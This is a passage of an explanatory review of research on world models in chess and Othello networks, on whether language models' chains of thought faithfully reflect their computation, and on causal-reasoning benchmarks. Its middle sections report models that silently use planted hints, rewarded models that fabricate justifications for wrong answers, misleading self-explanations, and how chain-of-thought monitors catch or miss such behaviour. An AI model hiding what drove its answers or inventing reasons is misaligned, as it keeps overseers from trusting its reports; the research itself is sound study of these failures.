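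However, the networks that used data from further back predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who chose the network with the best predictions would therefore have rejected the one that represented the forces.

Checking predictions one at a time can miss another kind of error. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, studied networks that generate paths for moving objects. Each path could look plausible even when the paths taken together had the wrong distribution of a physical quantity, such as energy or distance travelled.

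### Chess networks that always break the rules eventually

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for mistakes in 24 chess networks. They trained networks in four ways on each of six collections of games. Three collections contained games of random moves, and three contained games by people or chess programs. In ordinary tests, the networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

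The researchers then had each network play against an opponent that tried to make it break the rules. The most effective opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each of the 24 networks played 1,000 games, and all of them made illegal moves. Against the networks trained on random games, this opponent succeeded in at least 97% of games.

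Networks trained on a large collection of human games broke the rules much less often, at least when play began with openings from the training data. The standard network trained on 16 million of these games broke the rules in fewer than 40% of games against the same opponent, but its tendency to play sensible moves kept it in familiar positions. When the researchers began with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86%. Many of the 24 networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, although a player who kept track of the board would have no reason to go wrong at that point.

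Probes could read the board from these networks, but Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that most of them used it. An opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was not very good at causing illegal moves. When it did cause one in the networks with the most data, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in 81% to 98% of cases, so the correct information was often available in the network when it made the mistake. Training networks to report the board as well as predict moves barely changed how often they broke the rules.

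Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had reached the opposite conclusion. He trained two smaller networks on 16 million human games, then erased a piece that the network was about to move from its internal representation of the board, without changing the list of moves it received. Before the edit, only 41% of its moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal in the larger of the two networks and 90% in the smaller. The edits also made other pieces less distinct in the internal representation, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

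The disagreement may come from which layers the researchers probed. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while in Karvonen's networks the board was most readable about three quarters of the way through. By the last layer, a network has nearly finished choosing a move, so the board represented there may no longer affect the choice. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on variants of Othello, supports this explanation. It found that editing the last layer could only relabel the output, not redirect the calculation that had produced it. The chess study therefore shows that the networks break the rules and that the board in their last layer has little influence, but not that they never used a board in earlier layers.

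### What the training data and the design changed

The networks trained on random moves usually learned more of the rules. Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The random-game version had a compression score of 0.98 and the championship version 0.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, the random-game version completed 97% of games legally and the championship version 5%. Good players and efficient drivers visit only a small part of their world, so a network that imitates them gets little information about the rest. This fits the theorems on agents, which imply a full model only for agents that cope with a wide range of conditions or goals.

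The comparison is not entirely fair, because there was also much more random data. The championship collection contained about 140,000 games, and the random one contained 20 million. A lack of data was probably part of the problem with human games, since Karvonen's edits worked and he used 120 times as many human games as the larger of the two championship collections. But quantity is not the whole explanation, because the taxi network trained with simulated traffic scored slightly worse on compression than the one trained on the shortest routes, despite having ten times as many routes and many more weights. In chess, larger collections made networks more reliable whatever kind of games they contained, but random games did not make the networks safe from a determined opponent.

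Longer training and an additional training goal also helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment on the random walks, with six passes through the data where Vafa and colleagues had used one. The standard network had a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of routes with random detours at three quarters of the turns. A second network, which also learned to predict its own next internal state, scored 0.71 and completed 95% of the routes. The added goal encourages the network to keep a compact summary of where it is. Of all the networks Beckmann and colleagues compared, the one trained with this method had the most accurate representation of streets.

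None of these changes produced a network that always followed the rules. But the results show that success or failure in one experiment may be specific to its combination of data and design.

### From small networks to large ones

The networks in these experiments have between 25 million and 1.5 billion weights, and each was trained on only one small world. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board. These models vary widely in design and training, so the internal board found in Othello-GPT was not peculiar to that network, but the result is still limited to Othello.

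Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it usually judged at least one further clue to be possible after one set and impossible after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the highest score of any model was 0.53. This resembles the taxi results, where good answers also came with an inconsistent picture of the situation. All of these models are now old, so the figures can't be used to estimate how current models would do.

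The small worlds are also unusual in having a fixed list of states and one certain result for each action, and training a larger network does not change this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* cautions that a model that can track an Othello board cannot be assumed to track a world that is open-ended, noisy and unpredictable. A large language model may do better than a small network that saw only moves, because it has learned from a far wider range of material, including explanations of rules. However, it also has many more situations to confuse with each other.

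The method is the safest part of these experiments to carry over to medicine. Rewording a patient's case, as Queloz and Beckmann suggest, works like a compression test. A tester can also give a medical model unusual cases, or ask it a new question whose answer follows from facts it has already used correctly. If a model of any size fails, its high score on ordinary cases was misleading. A pass is harder to interpret, because nobody can list all the states of a patient as Vafa and colleagues could list the intersections of Manhattan. Without such a list, medicine also lacks a simple safeguard. A chess program can reject its network's illegal moves with a few lines of ordinary code, but a hospital has no complete set of rules for checking a treatment plan.

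## Checks of whether models' explanations match their computation

A doctor who has no rules for checking a treatment plan can still read a language model's reasons for it. These reasons help her only if they are faithful, meaning that they match the computation that produced the plan, and she can't tell that by reading them. Researchers have tested faithfulness by changing a model's input and checking whether its explanation mentions the change. They have also looked inside models to trace the computation behind an answer.

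### The hint test

The best-known outside test has four steps.

1. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. She asks again, adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. She keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. She counts how many of the explanations in these cases mention the hint.

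If the model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the mention rate is 25%. The other 150 explanations leave out the hint, even though it probably changed the answer.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues biased models by, for example, arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. If the right answer in every example is A, a model may favour A and argue for it without mentioning the pattern.

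Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two reasoning models from early 2025, using six types of hint. Anthropic reports that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Some prompts told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. For these prompts, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

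Chen and colleagues expected that a model trained to rely more on its chain of thought would mention more of what influenced it. They trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The rate at which Claude mentioned these influences first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at rates of 28% and 20%.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is about what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint wrongly points to fish. The model responds with a long argument that fish is the right answer.

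Anthropic acknowledges that exam questions with planted hints are contrived, and that these questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought.

### What counts as a mention

Later studies have found much higher rates. In early 2026 Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the same types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. DeepSeek R1, one of the 12, scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found for it.

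Some of that difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young used three methods to check whether the chains of thought for the same 10,276 switched answers acknowledged the hint. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found that 74.4% did. The figure was 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge.

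Claude Sonnet 4 had the stricter task of judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that the professor prefers C, then works through the chemistry and concludes that the answer is C. It has mentioned the hint but presented the chemistry as the reason. The table shows how much this distinction matters for each type of hint.

| What the hint consists of | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
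|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Code that appears to grade the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Notice of unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of judge can even change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The gap between Chen and colleagues' 25% and Young's 89.9% is therefore not good evidence that models have become more faithful. But even the most lenient method found no acknowledgement in about one case in six.

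*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than other language models do, which is early evidence that training can help. But people who read only the final answer may not benefit. In a keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Several companies now show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which makes their newest models harder for outsiders to test.

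A high mention rate can also be misleading if a model follows hints often. The share of all hinted questions on which it follows the hint without saying so is

silent use = following rate × (1 − mention rate).

A model that follows 5% of hints and mentions a quarter of those follows a hint without mentioning it on 3.75% of questions. A model that follows half of its hints and mentions 80% of those has a much higher mention rate, but it follows a hint without mentioning it on 10% of questions.

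### Cues that an agent finds for itself

AI agents get information from emails, files and web pages as well as from users' messages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the user's preference might affect the answer, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees. The models learned of the preference either from the user's message or from a document returned by a tool. Some of these messages and documents stated the preference outright, and others only implied it, for example through the user's browsing history.

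The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to adapt the answer to the preference. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool than when identical text came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between tool and user cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Answers matched the preference only about half the time, so some of the unexplained matches may be coincidences. Still, the results suggest that a test with hints in the user's message can make an agent's chain of thought look more complete than it would be in use.

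### Contradictions without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompt to induce it. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, where one answer should be yes and the other no.

For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the chain of thought printed in the paper, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed chain of thought for this question, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for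 places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw only that one, but the model did not apply either standard consistently.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions and the errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The latest version of the paper, from 2026, gives these rates:

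| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. But they could partly predict the leaning towards yes or no from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, which suggests that the arguments sometimes came after the conclusion.

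The low rates for the reasoning models are compatible with the hint results, because this method detects only influences that make a model's answers inconsistent. If a model always picked the more famous of two cities as the larger, without mentioning fame in its explanations, its answers would stay consistent when the question was reversed, and the method would miss the influence.

### When a model needs the written steps

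Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chains of thought can mislead people and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to an option, but the model might then choose that option because it found a good argument for it.

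METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a more practical reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its chain of thought. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad and expects it to be most informative when a model can't do the task without one. Planning sabotage, for instance, would probably take many steps.

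To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change, which gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR attached the clues to mathematics questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The questions had no answer options, because a model may guess the hinted answer on its second try at a multiple-choice question. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue.

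METR examined 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen 3 235B used a clue that was too hard to use without a chain of thought. It found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps of working it out.

When METR required the model to mention that it was using a clue, models were not reliable even with complex clues. The looser standard does not require this, so a chain of thought passes even if it claims that the model saw 7 + 8 × 2 in a dream and then correctly works out 23. A reader could follow the calculation but would be misled about where the numbers came from.

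METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read each question and chain of thought, without seeing the clue, and judge whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of those without. Even for the easiest clues, it caught about 99%. This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can reveal misconduct that it doesn't openly state, although METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably. False alarms would also be a problem if misconduct were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would flag about 39 runs per 1,000, and only one of those would have used a clue.

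### Influences that need no steps of their own

A model may need a chain of thought for one part of a task while something else affects its answer silently. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on hard prediction tasks, including medical diagnosis, with models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They compared how often a model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. The share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

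R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it does not, sex influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. A chain of thought that reported the main influences would then mention sex as a factor at least that often.

The study included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the model can't have reached the answer first and then produced a chain of thought to justify it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

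These findings are compatible with METR's. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can take the patient's age into account without writing anything. METR's harder clues were different because the model had to work them out. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is reliable only for factors that themselves require long enough reasoning. If they are right, a chain of thought would be better at revealing an elaborate plan than a simple bias. For example, a refused loan applicant could read every step without learning that her sex had counted against her.

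Another way to test a chain of thought is to delete one sentence at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) did this with 16 models. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer to a medical question less than 2% of the time, but changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps.

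But a low figure does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful. If two symptoms each establish a diagnosis, a doctor could forget either one and reach the same conclusion. In their own results, Kimi-K2.5 relied on its written steps as a whole, solving 2% of mathematics problems without them and 96% with them, yet deleting a single step changed only about 1% of its answers.

### How circuit tracing works

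Researchers can look inside a model instead of inferring its reasoning from its answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for doing this. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of the active units explains little. The researchers therefore train a second network, a "cross-layer transcoder", to imitate the parts of the model that process information within each layer. The transcoder uses "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and many features correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. Replacing the original parts with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" that is easier to interpret.

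The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the corrected version adds back the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. The researchers also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

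contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second.

An "attribution graph", a diagram of the largest contributions, gives a hypothesis about how the model got from the prompt to its answer. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used this method in the test with the pregnant patient, also used it when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin without writing any steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. As with the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the changed answer shows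 that the model used the information about Texas. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model probably combined this two-step reasoning with a remembered association.

### An addition and the explanation of it

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between computation and explanation when they asked the same model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

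When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The method is correct, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation, but the graph contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but developed its own way of adding during training. Ordinary training does not force a model's explanation to match its computation.

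The model answered before anyone asked it to explain, so this is evidence about explanations given after the answer. A model that wrote out the carrying before answering might really rely on it.

Researchers have found similar problems with other kinds of self-report. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers added passages to models' chains of thought, telling them to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and giving a reason. Some reasons sounded sensible, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The passages affected what the models produced, but the models did not disclose this.

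*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested models' reports about their own condition. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt, and rated how unpleasant their current state was from 1 to 7 each time they used a tool. One tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" but did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, though the task was still impossible. A neutral tool had a smaller effect. The ratings did not track progress on the task, though Szeider allows that they might accurately reflect some internal state that the tool's description had changed.

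### How much of the computation tracing captures

The geography and addition examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest replacement model chose the same next piece of text as the original on only 50% of prompts. Adding a correction for a particular prompt makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret that part of the computation. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model drew on some words more than others.

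More seriously, a graph may match the model's behaviour and still misrepresent its reasoning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct connections, which gave the same outputs but left out the intermediate steps. The common training technique of penalising the transcoder for having many features active at once encouraged this. The researchers also found preliminary signs of this problem in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

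This error removes steps, so it does little to undermine the finding about Texas, which an intervention in the original model confirmed. But it casts doubt on direct connections like the one from Dallas to Austin, because the transcoder might have skipped steps in between.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used features to test chains of thought directly. They had five small models answer each question once with a chain of thought and once without, and identified the features active at the moment of answering in both cases. Then they removed these shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

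Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features).

Removing the shared features usually reduced the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two cases poorly predicted the size of the effect. A large overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than in general. Some of the features that mattered corresponded to ideas that the chain of thought never mentioned. Wang and colleagues studied only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written steps, so their results provide little evidence about problems that it can solve only with such steps.

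### Saliency maps and other post hoc methods

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as areas of an X-ray, that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a minimal test, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. It should change, because random weights erase what the network learned. Some simple methods passed, but maps from others, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the image, so they could look convincing whatever the network had learned. A map that passes the test does depend on the network, but it may still highlight the wrong things.

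Newer post hoc tools translate a language model's internal activity into words. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged three of these tools by whether they help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. They first collected examples of odd behaviour and found the causes by experiment. For example, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 attempts that a line of code would produce random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

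They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the change affected the behaviour.

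All three tools read a model's activity without changing it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter the activity, such as the interventions used to confirm attribution graphs, because a predictor could have used them to come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is not evidence against those methods. In practice, someone with access to a model can rerun it with a different prompt, as a lender can rerun its scoring program.

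The researchers also used their experiments to train models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models became substantially better at this, including on conversations from another source and on a version of the hint test, neither of which was used in training. Training them to write full explanations of their behaviour gave weaker, mixed results.

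## Tests of causal reasoning and prediction in language models

A model that can predict its own behaviour may still be wrong about what a treatment does to a patient. Researchers mostly use written questions to test models on cause and effect. The main difficulty is telling whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data.

### Recalling a cause

In the simplest test, a language model is given two variables and must say which one affects the other, for example whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) reported high scores on such questions for the language models of the time.

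Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating causal facts from their training text. A scientist could find out whether altitude affects temperature by measuring temperatures in many towns and on many mountains, but a language model needs only an encyclopedia article that states the answer. This account is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, and it would explain why models are only sometimes right, since text also contains false causal claims.

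The conjecture is that a model gives a correct causal answer only when the fact was in its training data and repeating that fact reduced the model's training error. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to prove because it would require finding the facts in the training data.

A language model that only repeats causal facts from its training text can still be useful. If someone had asked one why asthma patients with pneumonia rarely died, a recalled fact about intensive care would have given the hospital the explanation it needed. Recall doesn't help with a new drug, or with a hospital whose practices nobody has written about.

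### Taking away the familiar names

Testing models with invented variables is one way to rule out recall. Zečević and colleagues told models that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. Some questions used made-up words such as "quab" and "blaong". Of the six questions with only made-up words, GPT-3 answered none correctly and GPT-4 answered all correctly. GPT-4's two mistakes were on the nine questions that mentioned real events, where outside knowledge could interfere.

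No text states what a quab causes, so GPT-4's answers are evidence against the strongest form of the conjecture. But six questions is a very small test, and following a chain of stated causes is a small step that a model could learn from the wording of similar sentences.

Researchers can also check directly for memorised answers. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked GPT-5-nano to list the links in several causal diagrams often used as tests. The model reproduced "Asia", a small diagram about lung disease, almost perfectly. For another diagram, only two of its 15 links were correct. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to propose causal diagrams, replaced all variable names with X₁, X₂ and so on, and reworded the variables' descriptions. It found no sign that memorised diagrams explained the results.

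Tests can also use questions about recent discoveries, since a model cannot recall a finding made after its training ended. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for new tests based on science. Using recent material does not fully rule out recall, though, because a new trial often confirms what older papers suggested, and the model may have been trained on those papers.

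### Inferring causes from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, avoided real-world knowledge altogether. Their test, Corr2Cause, contains more than 200,000 questions about variables with names like A and B. A typical question is:

*A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. There are no other variables. Does A directly cause C?*

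The answer is yes. A and B would correlate if C caused both, or if C lay between them in a causal chain. The only remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C, assuming that no two effects cancel out exactly. If instead all three variables correlate, but A and B are independent among cases with the same value of C, the correct answer is no, because C may cause both or lie between them in a chain.

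About 85% of the correct answers in the test set are "no", so a program could score 85% without reading the questions. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that it finds. None of the 17 models they tried in 2023 did well. After further training on the questions, one reached 94.7, but it fell to 55.5 when they reworded the questions and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. It had mostly learned what the questions looked like.

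Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, ran the test on two reasoning models from early 2025, without training them on it. They gave the models a standard procedure for inferring causes from correlations, either in one prompt or split across four prompts with one step each.

| Corr2Cause | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 29.1 |
| Best of the 17 models without further training, 2023 | 33.4 |
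| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 |

Even with four prompts, o3-mini missed 22% of the valid conclusions, and 9% of the conclusions it accepted were invalid. Part of the improvement came from the researchers, who supplied the method and divided up the work. The experiment shows that these models could carry out a causal procedure fairly well, but not that they would have used it without being told to.

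### Calculating effects

CLadder, another 2023 test by a team that Zhijing Jin led, provides the causal relationships and the probabilities and asks for a yes or no. Its questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Here is an invented one in the same style:

*Age affects whether patients take a drug and whether they recover, and the drug affects recovery. Nothing else affects both. 40% of patients are old. Of the old, 75% take the drug; of the young, 25% do. Old patients recover 60% of the time with the drug and 30% without it. Young patients recover 80% of the time with it and 90% without it.*

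| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do those who take the drug recover more often than those who don't? | 67% against 79% | No |
| Intervention: would more patients recover if everyone took it than if nobody did? | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 80% = 72%, against 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 90% = 66% | Yes |
| Counterfactual: would those who took it have recovered less often without it? | 67%, against ⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 90% = 50% | Yes |

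The drug looks harmful in the first row because two thirds of the people who took it are old, and old patients recover less often whether or not they take it. The weights ⅔ and ⅓ in the last row are the shares of old and young patients among those who took the drug.

Scores on CLadder have risen a great deal. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.2% for o3-mini, 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 on a sample of 100 questions. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program. GPT-4 scored 71.0% on them, and GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

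### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores measure causal reasoning. In many CLadder questions about the effect of an intervention, a model only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". For one type of question, the answer is always no to "does X affect Y" and yes to "does X not affect Y". A random forest trained on superficial features, such as the question's length and which words it contains, scored 87%.

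They then deleted the description of the causal relationships, which is needed to derive the answer properly. The accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers also removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think the models probably picked up such patterns in training.

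They also tried CounterBench, a newer test whose counterfactual questions use abstract variable names. The middle column below covers CLadder's counterfactual questions about fixed rules, such as whether an alarm would have rung if nobody had pressed the button.

| | CLadder, all questions | CLadder, fixed rules | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
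| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |

The argument that CLadder is a poor test is convincing, but the argument that the models do not reason is weaker. On the questions about fixed rules, the random forest did no better than chance while both reasoning models got more than 93% right, so those superficial features cannot explain the models' success. Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, which is hard to explain if the model was only recognising a memorised pattern.

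The CounterBench scores are also odd, because models released years apart all scored about 50%, with or without reasoning. It may be that none of them can answer such questions, or there may be a problem with how the questions or expected answers are worded. The random forest's 79% shows that CounterBench, too, has superficial patterns.

With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on CLadder's questions about collider bias, getting 30% of them wrong. Collider bias is a false link between two variables that appears when someone selects cases by a common effect of both. The collider bias questions are the ones whose answers depend only on the wording.

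*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that checks whether a model's answers to counterfactual questions are consistent. The test has no answer key, so a model has less to memorise. Rejecting inconsistent answers also improved several models' results on reasoning tasks.

### Agents that have to find the cause

In real use, agents are not given a causal diagram. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls. An agent can run 15 experiments, changing any controls it chooses, before it recommends a fix and explains the cause. The researchers assigned each control's role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses does not help.

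A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best known fix. GPT-6 Astra found a passing fix in 53% of cases. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them did so in 51%. An agent can repair a system and still misunderstand what was wrong with it. When the agent also had to explain the cause correctly, the success rate was 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5.

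The averages hide large differences between problems:

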